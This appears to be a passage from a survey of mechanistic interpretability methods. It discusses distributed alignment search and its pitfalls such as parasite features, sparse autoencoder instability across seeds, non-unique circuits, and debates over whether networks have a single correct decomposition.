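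DAS identifies a subspace but not the axes inside it, because rotating the rows of R among themselves leaves RᵀR unchanged. Zaghw and colleagues proved a more general result for coordinates divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. Any invertible change within the blocks preserves every abstraction of this form, as does reordering the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

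Their example starts with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. It replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are equal, and keeps x₂ as y₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Recovering x₁ also requires both y₁ and y₂, so the two original variables are no longer stored in separate coordinates.

In an early application of DAS to language models, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) found directions for grammatical number and gender in Pythia-1B that strongly affected agreement. Each variable has only two values and comes directly from a word in the sentence. Finding the intermediate results of a calculation is a harder test for DAS.

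### How Llama 3.1 8B adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, 24-hour time and ordinary sums. For each task, they trained subspaces for the starting point, the number of steps and the answer, using the final token at every layer. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums.

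The calculation takes place in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, swapping the subspace for the starting month or the number of steps produced the predicted answer in over 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting-month subspace fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer subspace produced the predicted answer every time. Ordinary sums showed the same pattern, although the researchers had trained the subspaces for each task separately.

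The model could reach the answer by moving six steps from August around a circle of twelve months, or by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. To find out which it does, Feucht and colleagues took the activations representing the answer to "6+8=" and patched them into a question about months. The model then tended to say "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. For weekdays and hours, patching also produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

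When the researchers patched in the reverse direction, inserting the layer 18 activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The activations at layer 18 therefore hold the sum, which the model has not yet converted to a month. The model output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added 100 and output, for example, 114 instead of 14.

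The same patch helps explain the model's mistakes. For questions the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

Engels and colleagues reported that similar models compute with the circles on which they represent days and months. Feucht and colleagues found such a circle at the token that names the starting point, but at the final token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. This model seems to use circles to represent the question and the answer, but something else to do the addition.

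That something else is a set of circles with periods suited to decimal numbers, like those in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

where n is the sum and T is the period, and they could recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the same probes to change n in the other tasks. For "four months after March", n is 7, and moving it to 6 should make the model say "June" instead of "July". The steering worked, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal, so other parts of the activation probably carry information about the sum too.

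They also found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that help compute the sum in all four tasks. These neurons form groups according to the period they work with.

The transfers between tasks are stronger evidence than the high IIA scores. Researchers train each subspace to produce the answers that their algorithm predicts, so a high score partly reflects that training, whereas the subspace for the months task was not trained to produce 14 in an addition prompt.

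### Patches through a dormant pathway

DAS can also find a direction that gives the right answers even though the network doesn't use it, which Makelov and others (2023) called an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second makes a plural verb more likely when it is positive, but it is 0 on all normal inputs.

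Swapping the first coordinate does nothing because no layer uses it, and swapping the second does nothing because it is always 0. Now swap the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a plural source, (1, 0), into a singular base, (−1, 0):

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model assigns a higher probability to a plural verb than to a singular one. The patch converts a difference along the unused coordinate into activity along the dormant one. DAS would appear to have found the variable for number, although the model computes the verb in some other way.

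Makelov and others objected that these patches rely on the network's null space, the directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and others (2024) replied that a patch can use the null space and still be faithful. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), their reason is that a layer may store a variable along a direction that is not at right angles to the null space of later layers.

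In the two-neuron code for S and c, for example, the answer S + c is √2 times the first neuron's activation, so the second neuron has no effect on it. The layer stores S along (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two neurons, so patching S changes both neurons. A rule against any use of the null space would reject this patch, even though it changes only the value of S.

A better test might be whether an ordinary input could produce the patched activation. In the addition example, the swap gives (8.49, 4.24), which is also the activation for the ordinary input 4, 5, 3. In the verb example, it gives (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces. Grant and others (2025) study such activations and distinguish harmless from harmful cases.

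### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace, but some representations are curved. Researchers could instead learn an invertible nonlinear map φ of the activations h, swap one coordinate of φ(h), and apply the inverse map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, 2025) showed that if φ can be any such map, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

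This is possible because φ can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and φ gives each activation two labels, one for the value of a variable V and one that identifies the input. Activations from ordinary inputs must get their true labels. But a swap combines the source input's value of V with the base input's identifier, and usually no ordinary input has that pair of labels. The inverse of φ can therefore map the pair to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output the answer the algorithm predicts.

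The swap then works whether V is a + b or b + c. It even works if V is a − b and the algorithm then adds 2b + c. The map does the computation, so a successful swap gives no information about the steps inside the network.

This construction requires that different inputs produce different activations, since φ could not otherwise tell them apart. For each answer, there must also be enough spare activations that make the network give it. Finally, the network must agree with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, because swapping in the same value of V changes nothing. None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers. Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite evidence that transformers meet the first condition.

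Tests on new inputs offer some protection, because a table built for one set of inputs may not work on others. However, a flexible map φ might learn the algorithm itself and pass those tests too. Researchers therefore have to limit φ, which means assuming something about how networks represent variables.

### Parasite features

Limiting φ to linear maps does not remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues consider an algorithm that no competent model follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". But a model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect the two, so that swapping the gender changes the verb. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

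For an invertible linear map Φ, swapping the first coordinate gives

h′ = h_base + ( r · (h_source − h_base) ) w

where r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of its inverse. The swap measures the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. The only restriction is that r · w = 1. In ordinary DAS with one dimension, r and w are the same vector.

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second controls the verb, which is singular at −2 and plural at 2. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −2) and (1, −2). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), swapping from "woman" into "man" gives

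(−1, −2) + 2 (1, 3) = (1, 4)

and the verb becomes plural. A larger entry in w would move the second coordinate further still. Ordinary DAS can't amplify the difference in this way. Its best choice is the direction (1, 1)/√2, which gives (0, −1) and leaves the verb closer to singular.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can connect any two such directions if

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation)

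Along the first direction, *separation* is a distance from the midpoint between the two classes that every input must exceed, and *spread* is the largest difference between inputs of the same class. Along the second, *threshold* is how far from zero an activation must be to determine the output, *reach* is the furthest any activation gets from zero, and *gap* is the smallest distance between an activation and the threshold. Tight, well-separated classes easily meet this condition. For rotations, the separation must exceed reach plus threshold, and variation within each class must also stay below a limit. DAS is therefore safer than a general linear map, but still vulnerable.

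The researchers tested maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activation, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with stronger effects than rotations had. The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B.

In GPT-2 Medium, rotations worked about as well as the more flexible maps. At the best layer, a rotation made the verb form that the absurd rule requires more than 12 times as likely relative to the other form. Sutter and colleagues mention parasite features as one possible cause. If they are right, ordinary DAS can produce strong evidence for a rule the model does not follow.

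#### Carrying the one

Besides the absurd rule, the researchers tested a plausible one. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Mueller and others had proposed this algorithm in a 2025 benchmark, where they could not find the variable using rotations. The swap succeeded with the slightly more flexible map.

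Sutter and colleagues argue that this success is spurious. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and the accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

An ablation experiment supports their argument. The model answers 99.1% of two-digit sums correctly, compared with 98.8% when the two-dimensional subspace is removed and an average of 99.12% when random subspaces of the same size are removed. Sutter and colleagues do not treat this result as proof, because other parts of the model might compensate for the missing subspace.

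They also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For both the carry and the absurd rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that controlled the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be the same.

Parasite features are harder to rule out than the illusions that Makelov and others described, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case of parasite features. The direction that controls the output need not be dormant, so a patched activation can look entirely normal. Wu's reply doesn't help, because the objection is now that the patch connects two directions that the model does not connect, rather than that it uses the null space.

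The argument's weak point is showing that two directions are unconnected. Sutter and colleagues define this only informally. They accept as evidence either that the directions concern unrelated properties of the text or that they do not interact in the model's computation. Gender and verb number in English are clearly unrelated, but the carry and the tens digit are related, so the argument there depends on the control experiments. The model may also represent the carry in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot find.

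Feucht and colleagues' results look fairly secure by comparison, because they used rotations and their patches between tasks produced results that the subspaces were not trained to give. Other DAS studies could add Sutter and colleagues' control, which is to train the same kind of map for an algorithm that the model cannot be following. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence that the model follows either.

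### Separating the inputs where a hypothesis works

Many alignments have a middling IIA, which is hard to interpret. A score of 0.78 could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method to tell these two cases apart.

They first discard the inputs the network gets wrong and find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS. They then draw a graph with one point per input and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. A group of inputs in which nearly all pairs are connected (at least 98% in their experiments) is a *bucket* where the hypothesis works. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

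Their main example is a version of GPT-2 Small that they trained to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ states whether two tokens in the prompt are equal or different. Each is true half the time, and the network is 99.7% accurate. Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis that had only one variable, the answer o₅. At one position in layer 7, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78.

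The graph showed why. In the first bucket, "o₁ and o₂" was nearly always false, so the answer was o₃, while in the other bucket it was nearly always true. The alignment had found a feature that tracks o₃, which is enough for swaps within each bucket but not between them. A calculation supports this explanation. If a feature held only o₃, a swap would fail only when the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂". This happens in 3/16 of pairs, giving an IIA of 0.81.

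The researchers therefore added a variable for "o₁ and o₂", and DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it. When they repeated the procedure on a weaker alignment for this variable, they found o₁. They recovered the whole algorithm this way, though they already knew what they were looking for.

The method could be used to excuse a bad hypothesis, since one can usually find some inputs on which the hypothesis works. The classifier guards against this by testing whether the boundary between the buckets also holds for new inputs. But the method can't detect parasite features, because a parasite that gives the predicted answer for every pair would put all the inputs in one large bucket.

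### Locating variables by optimal transport

DAS finds a subspace at one place in the network, so researchers have to repeat the training at every layer and token where the variable might be. In *PLOT*, Chang and colleagues first narrow down the places by comparing how swaps affect the output.

With the earlier base 1, 2, 3 and source 4, 5, 6, swapping S in the algorithm raises the answer by 6, and swapping c raises it by 3. If swaps at three sites in the network raise the answer by 5.8, 3.1 and 0, the first site probably holds S, the second probably holds c, and the third is irrelevant. PLOT records these effects over many pairs of inputs, which gives every variable and every site a list of numbers.

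It then matches the two collections of lists using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of points to another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching a variable with a site is the squared distance between their lists. The match can divide a variable among several sites, which suits distributed codes, and one version of the method can leave irrelevant sites almost unmatched. A first round might select a layer, and a second might select groups of neurons or principal components within it.

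The researchers tested PLOT on a logic task, on binary addition in a small recurrent network, and on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B. On the multiple-choice questions, swapping the principal components that PLOT selected came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS without gradient training. Using PLOT to choose where to run DAS matched the accuracy of a full search on binary addition in less than a third of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, it came close to the full search's accuracy and was about 20 times faster.

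The swaps that use principal components may also be less prone to parasite features, because nobody trains those directions to fit the algorithm. But PLOT still scores a site only by how swaps affect the output, and a parasite feature is a direction with exactly the right effects.

### Discovering abstractions without a hypothesis

All these methods require a researcher to propose an algorithm. This is easy for addition but impossible for a task that nobody understands, such as predicting how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the activations instead.

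Saulus and colleagues' method assumes that groups of neurons affect each other through a small number of hidden quantities, called *factors*. Suppose that neurons 1, 2 and 3 each influence neurons 4, 5 and 6, which makes nine connections. If all this influence depends on one quantity, such as the sum of the first three neurons' activations, a single factor can replace the nine connections with three into the factor and three out of it. They prove that if a network has this structure, the causal model over its factors is an abstraction of the network.

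Different sets of factors could produce the same connections, so the researchers add a condition. Each factor must have at least one *anchor* on each side, meaning one neuron that influences only that factor and another that is influenced only by that factor. The other neurons may take part in several factors. The pattern of connections then determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order. It does not determine the scale of their values and, if the rules are nonlinear, may not determine the shape either.

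The method learns the connections and the rules together by searching for the model that best predicts the activations in normal use and under interventions. The researchers tested it on synthetic systems with known factors. In settings where the theory predicts that the factors can be recovered up to scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because mixing the true factors by a random rotation still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where the researchers tried it. The learned factors always did better in those settings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.93, but sometimes only slightly. When the rules were nonlinear in both directions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

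For a first test on a real task, divisibility by 6, Saulus and colleagues trained networks with only 96 hidden neurons each. Large language models may not meet the anchor condition, which allows most neurons to be polysemantic but requires every factor to have some neurons of its own. A layer with more features than neurons has too few neurons for that.

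## Whether there is one correct decomposition

Saulus and colleagues had to assume that every factor has some neurons of its own to prove that their factors were unique. Most ways of decomposing a network have no such proof, and researchers disagree about whether a single correct decomposition exists.

### Joints and levels

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". On this view, a network develops mechanisms during training, and a good decomposition recovers them, whatever the researcher expected to find. The view is attractive because networks often solve problems in ways people would not have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Some image models identify fish by the fingers of the person holding them, and a researcher looking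 only for fins and scales would miss this.

Sharkey and colleagues do not claim that anyone has found the correct way to divide a network into parts. They think the field still lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature, and they cannot tell whether superposition is a true account of networks or just a useful one. They hope that a theory of why networks generalise to new inputs will identify the right parts, but researchers cannot yet easily use any such theory to do this.

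Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one correct division. They defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that science often needs several models of the same system, each suited to a different aim. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. The firing of a neuron is one step in an account of a brain circuit, and it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, a researcher can treat an attention head as one part in an explanation of how a model copies a name, then divide the head into pairs of query and key directions.

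Pluralists think the best level depends on the researcher's goal. Editing one behaviour requires knowing which weights produce it. Monitoring a model for deception may require only a signal that reliably tracks deception, even if nobody knows how the model computes it. Predicting answers to arithmetic questions may require only a causal model with three variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise treats studies of neurons, features, circuits and populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales.

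The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a network could have joints at several levels, just as an animal has both organs and cells. They do conflict when two divisions at the same level cut across each other. If two dictionaries for one layer contain different latents, someone who believes in joints has to say that at least one of the dictionaries is wrong.

### Training the same SAE twice

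If an SAE recovers features that exist in the network, its random starting weights should not affect which ones it finds. One encouraging early result came from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the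 same partner. 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

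The network and the data were the same in each of these runs, so the disagreement shows that the SAE's training objective does not determine a single dictionary. The network could still have natural features. The amount of disagreement also depends on the method, which helps explain the earlier results. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, fewer active latents, longer training, and a ReLU instead of TopK.

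Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's decoder direction had a close match in the other runs. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignores the encoder. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of runs. They called latents stable if they recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. The proportions varied with the type of SAE:

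| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones.

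Some unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three latents spaced 120 degrees apart, and another SAE does the same with its latents turned by 60 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent has a match, although both SAEs represent the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and confined 20 others to a shared plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

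In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for those of other runs, which fits the same explanation. But by the paper's measure, the unstable latents take up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing the subspace they share leaves a lot undecided. If the explanation is right, that subspace is a better candidate for a natural unit of the network than any latent inside it.

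The strongest evidence that stable latents reflect the network is that most of the stability disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well there. Stability is therefore evidence of something the network learned in training, which good description scores alone are not. But a stable latent can still be a poor unit. Feature absorption lowers the loss, so every run may learn a "starts with S" latent with the same kinds of gaps.

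### Larger dictionaries and compound latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes.

One test of completeness was to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Others improved it. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", which an SAE with 768 latents lacked. The smaller SAE's squared error was higher by 0.48 when this latent was inactive and by 0.77 when it was active. In all, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

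To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE described each of the other SAE's 49,152 latents using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

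The sparsity penalty can produce compound latents like this. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents per object, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the network computes colour and shape separately. This is related to feature splitting, but here a latent in the larger dictionary combines several from the smaller one.

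The compound latents show that larger SAEs do not converge on atomic units, but they are weak evidence about whether the network has such units, partly because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A model needs more than a list of categories to represent Einstein's biography, and the additional information may be in the variance that the meta-SAE did not explain. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

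### Several circuits for one behaviour

In a very small network, researchers can test whether there is only one correct circuit by checking every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute logical functions. One of their networks computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations in total. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched, they found 159 mappings. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

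These counts mix two kinds of ambiguity. In the first, different circuits use the same algorithm. If three neurons all compute "a and b", and the rest of the network needs only one of them, there are seven ways to keep at least one, and each gives a perfect circuit. The second kind is more serious because the algorithms themselves differ. For example, exclusive or can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two have different intermediate steps. If both fit the same network, the tests have failed to show how it computes its answer.

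In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the milder kind in language models. The models had to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and extracted circuits with an algorithm that removes any connection whose loss barely changes the output. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, as if the models had extra machinery for them.

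But the connections found only for rare words also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the extraction algorithm, which must choose among redundant connections and can choose differently when the data changes slightly. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests correctly detected two mechanisms.

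The redundancy is a property of the network, but the method determines which circuit is chosen. Results also depend on whether a circuit is tested at the level of components or connections. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, not just the connections the algorithm selected. In this study, doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

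*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the exhaustive approach to neuron groups in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Tests of the same neurons also led to opposite conclusions depending on whether the neurons were set to zero or had their values replaced with ones from other inputs, so the choice of ablation may explain some of the disagreement between circuits.

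Different networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. It tested every set of hidden units in each network to find the smallest one that carried the answer in over 90% of swaps. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A search algorithm could not have caused this variation, because every set was tested. So behaviour does not determine the mechanism, but each network could still have a single correct decomposition.

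### What makes a decomposition wrong

Pluralists who judge decompositions by their usefulness have to explain how one can be wrong. Williams and colleagues answer that a decomposition should support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers can therefore choose questions to suit their goals, but a decomposition is still wrong if it leads them to false answers about the network.

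Whatever the goal, we can test a decomposition by checking whether it predicts the effects of interventions that were not used to find it. For example, some attention heads have a backup head that compensates when they are ablated. Someone who ablates each head separately and treats the two as independent will underestimate the effect of ablating both, so this decomposition is wrong whether the goal is to edit the model or to monitor it. The idea of a special circuit for rare words failed a similar test because the circuit's connections should have mattered mainly for rare words but did not.

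This check can rule out some decompositions, but more than one may pass it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, and that a different choice of variables gives a different interpretation. An unrestricted nonlinear map can also match a network to any algorithm. A second standard is needed to exclude explanations that predict well only because they are as complicated as the network, or because the map itself performs the computation.

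*Description length* is one possible criterion for choosing between decompositions. It counts the bits needed to write down the parts, to describe each activation using those parts, and to correct the remaining errors. Unlike the sparsity penalty, it therefore counts the bits needed for every additional latent. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that it might be a better target than sparsity, but they add that perhaps no such measure is enough.

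The coloured shapes show that which dictionary gives the shorter description can depend on the code. Suppose each latent's direction consists of 768 16-bit numbers, so the three extra latents in the larger dictionary take 36,864 bits. A simple code for the smaller dictionary picks any two of six latents, which takes log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits per object. The code for the larger dictionary picks one of nine, which takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The larger dictionary therefore saves 0.74 bits per object and gives the shorter description after about 50,000 objects. But if the code for the smaller dictionary takes into account that every object has exactly one colour and one shape, it also needs only 3.17 bits, and the smaller dictionary always gives the shorter description.

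Which decomposition counts as simplest therefore depends on the code, the amount of data and how accurate the description has to be, so the answer still depends partly on the researcher's goals. Two decompositions can also be equally simple. For example, both algorithms for exclusive or need three gates if they are built from two-input logic gates that can also invert their inputs. Méloux and colleagues likewise argue that simplicity does not single out one explanation.

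In practice, the two checks support a limited form of pluralism, because they can show that some decompositions are wrong for every purpose but may leave several that are right. The evidence from SAEs and circuits is consistent with this view, but it would also be consistent with a network that has natural divisions which current methods are too imprecise to find. The case for natural divisions would be stronger if a method found parts that recur across random seeds and model sizes and also predict the effects of new interventions.

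### The objection from complex systems

Some critics object to building explanations from small parts at all. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components linked by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists and psychologists start with large-scale patterns rather than tracing every molecule in the weather or every neuron behind a decision.

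Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been enough. They expect the explanation to leave out the unusual cases where a model is most likely to be dangerous. They recommend *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the individual parts.

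Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation is not reductionist in this sense. A mechanism is a set of organised parts that together produce something, and the parts can be of any size, from a molecule to a storm front. Representation engineering also divides activation space into meaningful patterns, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* counts the study of such patterns as one kind of mechanistic interpretability. Much of the dispute is therefore about which level to start from.

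Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue for starting at the top on the grounds that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But models would also withstand these losses if their parts were redundant and compensated for one another, and researchers discovered such compensation between attention heads by studying the heads themselves.

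The compression argument applies at every level, so the reply does not refute it. It is strongest against a single short explanation of a whole model. A long explanation can still be useful if people can study it one piece at a time, as engineers do with programs too large for anyone to remember. This works only if the pieces are separable, and the adversarial test of Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition suggests that so far they are only partly separable.
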